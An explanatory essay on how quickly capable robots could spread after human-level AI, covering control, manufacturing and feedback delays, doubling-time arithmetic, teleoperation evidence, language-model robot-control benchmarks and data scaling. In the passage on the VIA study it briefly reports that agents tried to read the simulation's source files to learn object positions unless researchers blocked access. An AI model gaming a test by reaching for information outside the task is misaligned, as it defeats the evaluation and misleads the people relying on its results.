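# How quickly capable robots could spread after human-level AI

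## The question, its terms and the range of answers

Once AI can do the cognitive work that people do, it could in principle also direct machines that do physical work: industrial arms, vehicles, drones, and humanoid robots with a head, two arms and two legs. Estimates of how long such machines would take to become common vary widely. One estimate at the fast end is a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects production to climb from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years of human-level AI. At the slow end, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, allows 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more in his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

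Each of these answers measures time from a different event. They also count different things, with Binder referring to production and Lee to the number of robots in use. These differences explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it.

### Terms

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a system that did an engineer's job for ten times an engineer's salary would give companies little reason to build robot factories. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for either. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) observes that the meaning of AGI has shifted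 since the term appeared only in technical papers.

"Singularity" is an even looser term. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as a hypothetical scenario in which AI far surpasses human capabilities and speeds up technological development. The most useful definition for discussing the spread of robots is the period that begins with human-level AI. "Takeoff" is the transition from human-level AI to a transformed world. It is fast if it takes months or a few years and slow if it takes decades.

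An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in cognitive capability as AI improves AI, whereas an industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production as robots and factories build more robots and factories. The second term comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The note describes a large array of machines, spread over many factories, that can collectively make every machine in the array, rather than a single robot that assembles a copy of itself.

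In late 2026 people in the industry disagreed on whether human-level AI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in September that it had, but neither gave a definition or a test. On 22 November Elon Musk went further and announced superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rated Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, using a definition that excludes dealing with the physical world.

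### Why physical growth would trail cognitive growth

Musk's announcement followed news that an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV reports that other users objected that driverless cars already carry paying customers, and that a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has had 17 years of practice at everything else. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gap at issue in this exchange to persist for a while.

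They give three reasons why the industrial explosion would start later than the intelligence explosion. First, cognitive tasks cover a narrower range than physical ones, especially in AI research, which matters most for AI improving AI. Second, cognitive tasks produce documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings that a system can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Third, entirely virtual work avoids real-world frictions.

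Binder sees less of a gap. He argues that a system that can do every remote job has already mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them, so it needs only actuators. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different points. Forethought's intelligence explosion can begin when AI automates AI research, and an AI could excel at that and still drive a forklift badly. Binder starts from the automation of all remote work, which comes much later.

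The case that robots will lag behind AI is stronger for pace than for starting date. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies in parallel, but years would pass between the first perfect humanoid and the millionth. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system, so each cycle of robots making robots takes longer than a cycle of AI making better AI. Davidson and Hadshar also compare rates of improvement. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. The robot figure is their own guess, and its range includes the rate for chips, so it supports a lag only weakly, though the argument from copying does not depend on it.

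Growth in the physical economy could start late and still become very fast. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software, and how the physical economy might come to double weekly. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers, watching through cameras and microphones and advising each of them in real time. This could raise physical output severalfold while robots are still rare.

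### What would count as ubiquitous

The world has roughly 1.5 billion cars, which gives a benchmark for how many robots would count as ubiquitous. Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060, which it attributes to demographics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). Morgan Stanley projects over a billion by 2050 (IEEE Spectrum, *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*). Both banks count the working stock, the number of robots in existence at a given time. Most studies of how fast robots could spread give yearly production instead, and converting between the two requires an estimate of how long a robot lasts.

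When production is steady, the stock of robots equals yearly production multiplied by the years a robot lasts. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that a robot working round the clock lasts three years, and guesses that demand could reach about a billion robots a year. That gives a stock of about 3 billion, which is also Bank of America's number for 2060. If each robot lasted twelve years, making 250 million a year would sustain the same stock.

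During rapid growth the stock is smaller than this rule suggests, because most of the robots are new. Suppose yearly production *P* has doubled every year and robots last three years. The stock is then

*P* + *P*/2 + *P*/4 = 1.75 *P*,

so the year in which industry first made a billion robots would end with 1.75 billion of them at work.

Counting units can also mislead. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that industry made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. For the economy, the better measure is the share of physical work that robots do, which depends on the number of robots in use, the hours each one works and its speed compared with a person's. If Binder's "tens of millions" is taken as 30 million a year, three years of steady production would give a stock of 90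 million. A robot that works day and night puts in about three times a worker's hours, so at human speed those 90 million would do the work of 270 million people. Todd writes that billions of people do physical jobs. Taking two billion as a round number, the robots' share would be about 13%, which would be a huge change in any labour market but still well short of ubiquity.

Lee thinks robots could do most of the world's physical work while still depending on tens of millions of people. He expects many jobs in which a robot does 99% of the task and a human has to be on site for the remaining 1%, for example at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space with a fibre-optic cable.

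### Three delays

Between human-level AI and ubiquitous robots lie three separate waits.

The control delay lasts until AI can run robot bodies well enough for the work to be worth paying for. Demonstrations are a poor guide to its length, because a task that looks solved on video may prove brittle in deployment, as *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) warns. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Lee disagree about why today's humanoids are of little use. Cotra suspects the main reason is that the AI controlling them is bad. Lee also blames the bodies, which have hands without a human's sense of touch, short battery life and joints that wear out. If Cotra is right, human-level AI would remove most of the control delay almost by definition, but if Lee is right, people or AIs would still have to invent better hardware afterwards. *AI researchers debate what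 we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed by 2027, but gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

The manufacturing delay lasts until human-run industry can build robots in large numbers. Denain and Rivière study this delay separately. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks while ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers stay in charge, and ask how much robot production factories and parts would allow.

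The feedback delay lasts until robots are numerous and capable enough to speed up their own production by assembling other robots, building factories and generating training data. Denain and Rivière expect this effect only after the first few waves of production, because a few million robots add little to a human workforce of billions. Growth could then be very quick. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double its output about once a year, but that the first doubling, starting from today's economy, would take several years.

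The delays add up only where one has to finish before the next can begin. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoids a year that can do little useful work, so some of the manufacturing delay is running down while the control problem remains unsolved. A sudden breakthrough in control would leave less time for such overlap, and robots would be scarce for longer after it. The estimates also cover different stretches of the road:

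| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Delays covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion humanoids a year within about a year | Superintelligence | Yearly production | Control and manufacturing, with superintelligence directing both |
| Binder | Human-level AI | Tens of millions of robots a year | Manufacturing and feedback; he expects control to come quickly |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots able to do most manual tasks | Yearly production about three years later | Manufacturing only |
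| Lee | Working prototype with a human's physical abilities | 100 million to a billion robots in use | Manufacturing, including the work of making robots cheap and easy to repair |

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years therefore excludes the time needed to reach a good prototype. He does not think one is close, so his full timeline is longer.

### Doubling arithmetic

Most estimates of robot growth come as doubling times, and a single example shows how to use them. Denain and Rivière put production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids. A billion a year is 62,500 times as many. The number of doublings needed is

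log₂(62,500) = ln(62,500) / ln 2 ≈ 15.9,

or about 16. If production doubles every six months, the climb takes 8 years. If it doubles every year, 16. Todd, who starts from a rounder 10,000 a year, gets 17 years of yearly doubling.

Economists' models usually give a growth rate instead. For a quantity that grows continuously at rate *g* per year,

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*.

A growth rate of 0.03, or 3% a year, gives a doubling time of 23 years, and a rate of 0.69 gives a doubling time of one year. Yearly percentages need a small correction before they go into the formula. For example, growth of 30% from one year to the next, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, corresponds to *g* = ln 1.3 ≈ 0.26.

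| Doubling time of yearly production | *g* per year | Years from 16,000 to a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | 8 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 16 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 32 |
| 2.6 years (30% a year) | 0.26 | 42 |

The choice of target matters much less than the doubling time. Lowering the target from a billion robots a year to 100 million removes a little over three doublings, which saves about three years with a one-year doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from six months to two years adds 24 years.

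The same arithmetic can test the published answers. Growing from 16,000 to a billion a year within twelve months would require doubling every 23 days. Building a factory in six months is quick even in China, so an estimate of that kind has to rely on existing plants that now make something else. Binder's figure implies slower growth. Going from 16,000 humanoids to 30 million in five years takes about 11 doublings, or one every five and a half months, close to the six-month pace that Denain and Rivière measured for 2022 to 2025.

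Such a pace may not last. Denain and Rivière call the current humanoid trend anomalous, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Cotra asked Lee whether extrapolation would be justified if the number of robots with bodies as good as a human's were clearly doubling every year. Lee granted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but said repairs could still stop the trend, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying at any volume.

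These doubling times also refer to different quantities. The six-month figure is for yearly production of humanoids. Forethought's "on the order of a year", which becomes "a few years" by the end of its appendix, is for the stock of robots and other machines that do physical work. Binder's one year is for the total output of an automated economy, including steel and electricity. A new product can double much faster than the economy around it while it is small, because it draws on motors, metal and power that other industries already supply. Once it is large, further growth depends on those industries expanding. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time.

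## Remote operation as evidence that a capable AI could run robots

The control delay would be short if human-level AI could run robot bodies that exist today or that engineers could soon build. The main evidence that it could comes from machines with a person at the controls. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, built structures under water with remote-controlled submersibles, and performed surgery through robotic arms. Binder concludes from this record that hardware is not what holds robots back. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

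1. People already do skilled physical work through machines at a distance.
2. A human-level AI could do whatever a remote human operator does.
3. Existing or easily built bodies would therefore be enough for such an AI to do skilled physical work.

Both premises hold for some work. But the argument only shows that a capable AI could run robots in the jobs people can do by remote operation, and only at the speed people manage that way.

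### What remote operation shows about robot bodies

A surgeon who completes an operation through a robot shows that the robot's arms are good enough for that operation. A failure would be weaker evidence that the arms are inadequate, because the controls, the camera view or a delay in the connection could be at fault. Remote control therefore sets a lower limit on what a robot's body can do. That limit is high for a few tasks and unknown for most.

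Binder gives no figures for how much longer a job takes by remote control than by hand. The customers in his examples could accept slow and costly work because the alternative was to expose someone to radiation or send down a diver. A factory that wants to replace a worker on an ordinary shift doesn't have that reason to accept it.

Another of his cases is the split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Some amputees farm and weld with it, which is good evidence that a human brain can do a lot with a crude gripper. But they still have a human shoulder, back and sense of balance, so the case does not show what the same brain could do with a crude body.

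The remote-controlled robots that companies now use to record training data are more limited than Binder's examples suggest. The roboticist Benjie Holson lists their shortcomings in a passage that Rodney Brooks quotes with approval in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. The operator feels no force at the robot's wrists, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and has no sense of touch. Holson guesses from videos that precision is about 1 to 3 cm, which is fine for folding towels but far too coarse for starting a screw. Some of these limits come from the link between person and robot, and an AI that read the robot's sensors directly would avoid them, though it would still lack any information the sensors don't collect.

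A small experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing the controller separately from the body. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first phase, in which eight employees with no background in robotics worked in two teams to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. With some practice, people steering the robot by hand could nudge the ball back to its starting point, but neither team wrote a program that could. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) later gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. It took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team, but its program also failed to return the ball. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked.

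The robot's body was thus good enough throughout, but the failed programs could not detect and correct the ball's drift. This favours Cotra's view that the main problem is control. However, a beach ball does not require precise handling, and the experiment did not involve hands, which are central to Lee's doubts about the hardware.

### Touch

Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, argues that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robots lack. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense how hard the body is pushing and how hard something is pushing back. He thinks that no human-like robot hand has shown much dexterity beyond the single task in its demonstration video, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable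 enough for industry.

His most concrete evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles several attempts, resorts to straightening the matches in the box, and takes about four times as long to light one.

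This is one person doing one task, but it gives a rough estimate of the loss in speed, and she did still light the match. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed around the clock would do six hours' worth of human work a day, which is not far short of a shift. That speed could be acceptable for sorting parts overnight but useless on an assembly line where other machines set the pace. Robots may well slow down by more than a factor of four, since the woman kept all feeling in the rest of her hand and arm.

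Brooks also doubts that companies can solve this problem through training. He argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures in forms that preserve what people need. No comparable technology exists for touch, so a company that films workers' hands records the movements but not the forces. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest, as his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors ask why it does not build humanoids. His evidence on human touch does not depend on that interest, but his forecast is largely a matter of judgement.

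Binder replies that production demands dexterity because people designed it around workers with hands. A machine does not have to grip a screwdriver, since an engineer can mount the driver on the arm. Cameras can supply some of the information that fingertips do, and force sensors can supply more. Brooks himself describes a robot hand from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that has touch sensors in its fingers and palm. Industry's use of simple hands also suggests that they are enough for many tasks. The dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it.

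Brooks and Binder are largely arguing about different workplaces. Brooks is attacking the promise that a humanoid can do any manual job without changes to the work, and a missing sense of touch is a serious defect there. Binder needs robots to run factories, many of which would be new and could be designed to suit them. His reply is convincing for new factories but much less so for repairs in existing buildings, where someone may have to reach behind a panel and find a connector by feel. Redesigning the work avoids the wait for a better robot hand, but every redesigned process needs new equipment, which adds to the manufacturing delay.

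### Why so few robots have remote operators

If robot bodies were already good enough, employers could hire people in low-wage countries to operate them over the internet. Many people would take such work for a dollar or two an hour, yet almost nobody offers it, which at first glance suggests that the bodies are the problem. The number of remotely operated robots is hard to determine, because Epoch AI groups them with scripted robots when it notes that the two together make up the large majority of industrial robots in use. But remote labour has clearly not replaced local labour on a large scale.

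Binder's explanation is that remote control paid only where a person could not be present. A simple inequality shows how far this goes. Let *w* be the hourly wage of a worker on site, *r* the wage of a remote operator, *m* the hourly cost of the machine, and *s* the machine's speed as a fraction of the worker's. Remote operation saves money when

(*r* + *m*) / *s* < *w*.

If the operator earns as much as the worker, so that *r* = *w*, the machine has to be faster than a person to break even. Binder's explanation fits that case well, but it fits poorly when the operators are cheap foreign workers. Suppose, for illustration, that the worker costs $20 an hour, the operator $2 and the machine $5. Remote operation then saves money if the machine works at more than 35% of human speed.

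The same numbers also pose a problem for the argument from remote operation. Replacing the $2 operator with a free AI lowers the break-even speed only from 35% to 25%, so an employer who could not make money with cheap human operators usually could not make money with an equally skilled free AI either. The lack of remote workers is therefore evidence that machines have been too slow, too expensive or too narrow in what they can do. The short battery life and worn joints that Lee complains about add to the problem because both raise *m*.

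Two replies weaken the objection without removing it. The first is that *m* has been high because nobody built general-purpose bodies in volume, since there was no controller to make them useful. Cheap human operators could in principle have created the same demand for bodies, but affordable bodies are recent, and remote operators also need headsets and training and face a lag across continents. The second reply is that a better AI can make up for a worse body, so a sufficiently capable AI could do things with a crude body that a person could not. This works best for AI well above human level. An AI that only matched a human operator would need a body that a human operator could use profitably. The objection therefore counts heavily against the robots of the past decade but less against machines that companies have only begun to make.

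### Whether an AI could take the operator's place

The second premise is close to true by definition for Binder's AI, which can do every remote job, because steering a robot from another city is a remote job. But the definition does not settle whether systems that master mathematics, programming and office work will also be good at steering robots. Current models offer a partial test, since they are very strong at some cognitive work and have had little or no training in operating robots.

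An obvious concern is that language models may be too slow to control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates that balancing a legged robot by commanding its joints directly takes about 83 commands a second. Current language models manage 0.2 to 0.4, or 200 to 400 times too few. The study paused its simulator between commands so that slowness would not decide the result, but no model ever got a simulated humanoid up from the floor.

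Human operators steer a robot with a joystick while a controller inside it keeps it balanced, so they don't have to control each joint. A fairer comparison therefore gives the AI model a joystick too. Berman and colleagues did this with a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. The models could steer the robot to a visible goal but had trouble keeping track of where they had been and planning around obstacles that were out of view.

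On a physical robot, every model failed to complete one lap of an office corridor. Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a bin as being out of the robot's way, walked the robot into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards a glass door because the target was reflected in it. Greater speed alone would not prevent these mistakes. In the simulated tasks, a much simpler aid helped every model: a compass reading of which way the robot faced.

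So reaction time is a limit only when a robot lacks its own fast controller, but spatial judgement matters even when the robot handles its own balance. The ability to write good software did not automatically bring fast reactions or good spatial judgement. However, these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones do better with robot arms.

### Language models with robots as tools

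In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT AI researcher Phillip Isola expects many more such tests. He describes a language model using a robot as it would use a calculator or a web browser. Researchers long thought language models could plan a robot's work but were too slow, and understood space and physics too poorly, to control its movements. Isola believes the newest models, such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are beginning to overcome those limits.

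Engineers now fit each type of robot with its own customised model, which is slow. If Isola is right, a language model in a data centre could run any connected robot once a software update gave it access to the robot's sensors and motors, so many existing robots might become capable at about the same time. Isola grants that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

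He cites as evidence Anthropic's study and what he calls demos from two start-ups, Waddle Labs and Robocurve. Robocurve's founders caution in their Y Combinator company profile that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real robots. Measured success rates vary greatly with the task and the help the model gets.

| Experiment | Conditions | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
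| Berman and colleagues | Simulated arm, direct movement commands from camera images | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.5% |
| Berman and colleagues | Ten of those tasks, with a cursor that reports distance | Claude Mythos Preview | 32% |
| Stanford's VIA | Six simulated tabletop tasks, with an on-screen preview of each movement | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Embodied Agent Arena | 182 attempts at manipulation tasks from 13 sources | GPT-6 Astra | 42% |
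| Gym-Anything | 25 easier simulated tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% |
| Gym-Anything | 25 tasks closer to real physical work | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The perfect score comes from *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which the models worked with a virtual copy of the robot's gripper on a screen. The model moves the copy, checks its position from several angles, and then has the real gripper follow. Three OpenAI models of increasing strength succeeded in 38%, 73% and 100% of attempts. The arm and the tasks stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from better control. This is the clearest evidence that poor control has been holding robots back, at least for work a simple gripper can do. The objects also stayed still while the model worked, and each attempt could last up to an hour, or two hours for arranging seven coloured blocks, although successful attempts usually took far less.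 Hu and colleagues ran five further tasks on a physical robot with a mobile base.

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in seeing precisely where things are. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a Claude agent solved between 85% and 96% of tasks on three simulated benchmarks, but it had access to the simulator's internal state, which a real robot would not have. The 85% was on LIBERO. Berman and colleagues adapted their kitchen tasks from the same benchmark, and their best model completed those tasks 5.5% of the time. The two studies used different models and methods of control, so the gap does not isolate the effect of knowing where things are. Hu and colleagues found that agents tried to get this information by reading the simulation's source files unless the researchers blocked access.

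Models that write robot-control code do badly without ready-made routines designed by people, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. But a system that let the model break down the task and use additional tools matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks, even with only low-level routines.

Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, looked at individual movements instead of whole tasks. They had GPT-6 Astra state the purpose of each action, then classified the failures across 12 benchmarks. The model eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. Recovering from errors matters because small errors tend to compound in robots that have learned only by imitation. The model had the most trouble grasping objects and lining up tight-fitting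 parts.

Brooks would expect failures in exactly those places, but the failures do not show that a lack of touch is the cause, because misjudging depth by a centimetre produces the same errors. Du and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of failures involved the wrong object, category or order. But their test compares each action with the model's own stated intention, so a model whose stated intention was to pick up the wrong cup, and which did so, would not count as failing. GPT-6 Astra also judged the actions, though its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 400.

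Models do much worse at realistic work and with complicated robot bodies. None of the three models in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) completed any of the 25 harder tasks. On the easier set, success fell as robots gained more joints, and two of the models scored zero with humanoids. The third, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded only at football, by kicking the ball while the robot fell over. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which reports the Embodied Agent Arena results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed in all eight attempts to make a humanoid sit down, though in seven it found the seat and got within 20 cm of it.

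Language models may not need to solve this part themselves. Berman and colleagues also paired them with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. On 40 familiar tasks, every language model worsened the network's performance by overriding movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that the network could not do alone, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded by detecting when the network's proposed movements were wrong. A human-level AI with better judgement about when to intervene could leave fast movements to such a network, but the network first has to learn them from data on robots at work.

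## Robot-learning experiments and the need for physical practice

Networks learn fast movements from recordings of robots at work, which are scarce. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that controllers need a lot of data, but that recordings of people can supply much of it. If only robots could supply it, and a controller needed as much physical data as language models needed text, the control delay would last until there were enough robots to practise. Work that depends on force and contact is still hard to learn without practice.

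### How engineers train a controller

The usual controller is a vision-language-action model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

Engineers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, without any robot, so it can recognise a fridge door or a soup spoon. π0.7 builds on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A smaller network of 860 million parameters then produces the robot's movements.

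Next comes imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to make the operator's commands as probable as possible, by maximising the average over all recordings of

log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *o*, *C*).

Here *a* is the next stretch of commands, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, and *C* is the context, such as the instruction "open the fridge door". π0.7 produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the network computes a new set from fresh images.

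Imitation is laborious. In the passage Brooks quotes, Holson describes people recording the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Imitation also tends to limit a robot to its operator's skill. Reinforcement learning can go beyond that limit. The robot attempts the task itself, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Google ran an "arm farm" in which robots attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to turn an earlier model into separate specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

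π0.7 learned from recordings of those specialists, including their failures. Each recording carried labels for its speed, its quality and any mistakes, and when the robot is at work its prompt specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes. The general model performed about as well as the specialists and got through laundry and boxes faster. Versions that lacked either the labels or the recordings of robots working on their own did worse. Engineers can thus pass the results of one model's practice on to another instead of repeating the practice.

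### New rooms, new robots and new tasks

If a robot had to practise every task in every building, no realistic amount of data would be enough. Ai and colleagues therefore tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 jobs, such as tidying objects and cleaning up spills, each with three to six instructions. π0.7 followed many more of the instructions than its developer's two previous models.

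They also had it fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which they had collected no laundry data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots, tried the same task on the same arms for the first time. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the model in 80%. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the bigger arms better than the tilted grip that operators often used on the smaller robots.

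Success rates were mostly 60–80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a new robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. The robot failed when simply asked to do a long new job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person could talk it through the job. A model trained on those spoken instructions then did about as well without the person. Nobody had to record any new movements, and a capable language model could presumably give the instructions too. Ai and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure which tasks were truly new because their dataset is so varied.

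The start-up Generalist AI collects most of its data without robots. People wear cheap recording devices while they go about ordinary activities, and its latest model learned from more than half a million hours of such recordings. It then needed about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (2026) compares the success rates with those of the company's previous model, GEN-0:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
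|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose, and it acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 also involved better algorithms and learning from the robot's own attempts, so the improvement did not come from more data alone. The first two columns differ only in pretraining, so comparing them shows its effect more clearly. Even 99% success may be too low for some customers. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, or about 230 an hour, so at that success rate it would fail about once every 26 minutes.

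In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body and, according to the company, adapts to a new robot body in a few hours. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that, by DeepMind's own figures, the system is still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

### How performance rises with data

Developers of language models rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, the amount of data or the computing power. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers that found such laws in robotics too, but adds that controlled studies remain rare. Several have appeared this year, and most of them use video of people.

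*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) used egocentric video, which shows a task from the worker's own point of view. Its researchers pretrained models on different amounts of video and then trained and tested them all in the same way on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Success rose from 69.5% without the video to 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000. The results roughly follow

success rate = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *H*,

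where *H* is the hours of video. The last two figures imply that *b* is 4.4 percentage points, so every tenfold increase in video adds 4.4 points. Reaching 99% on this line would take about 200 million hours. The line has to bend eventually, because success cannot exceed 100%, and the gains were larger under unfamiliar conditions. Still, human video alone looks like a very expensive route to reliability. GEN-1 reached 99% on its three tasks with far less by adding practice on the tasks themselves.

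*EgoScale* (2026) measured the error in predicting human movements after training on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video. The error *L* closely followed

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*,

and lower error went with better performance on real robots. The paper defines *D* as hours, but the formula gives sensible values only if *D* is in thousands of hours, since otherwise the error would turn negative at about 3,000 hours. Even on that reading it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so progress must slow down before then.

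More human video does not help if the training method uses it badly. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested models on three real-robot tasks. A model trained without human video succeeded 55% of the time. With labels that described hand movements, success rose to 75% at 3,000 hours of video but fell back to 55% at 5,000 hours. The best method replaced the labels with codes that a network had learned for the changes between video frames, and it reached 85% at 5,000 hours. Each figure is based on 60 attempts, so chance could easily shift it by about six percentage points but is very unlikely to shift it by 30.

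Recordings from real robots follow the same pattern. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three types of robot.

A small model is probably adequate until the dataset becomes too large for it, which would explain why results on model size seem to conflict. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used about 20,000 hours recorded with hand-held grippers and found that model size made less difference than the amount of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports that, with 270,000 hours, models of about a billion parameters stopped improving while larger ones continued to improve.

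Hours are a crude measure of robot data. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their data and another without a random fifth. The first did substantially worse on new short tasks. Generalist AI likewise found that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume.

### The data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote contained about one year of data. He observes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

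A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, roughly 1,750 times the half a million hours (57 years) that Generalist AI has collected. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and at that pace collecting the rest would take almost 1,700 years. But its total grew from 270,000 hours that month to half a million by April 2026. If it kept growing by the same proportion every five months, the gap would close in about five years. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between these estimates shows how much the time needed depends on whether the rate of collection grows.

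The It Can Think blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates a gap of similar size by a different method. Suppose a robot's camera takes ten frames a second and each frame is worth one token, the unit in which developers count text. Matching the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2 would take 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 6,300 years. Its author raises this to 70,000 years because much of a robot's time would yield nothing useful. He then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulated data and by 10 again for human video, which gives 0.7 years. The last two steps assume that simulation and video teach different things. He concedes that robots may need fundamentally more data of their own if the hard part is contact between gripper and object.

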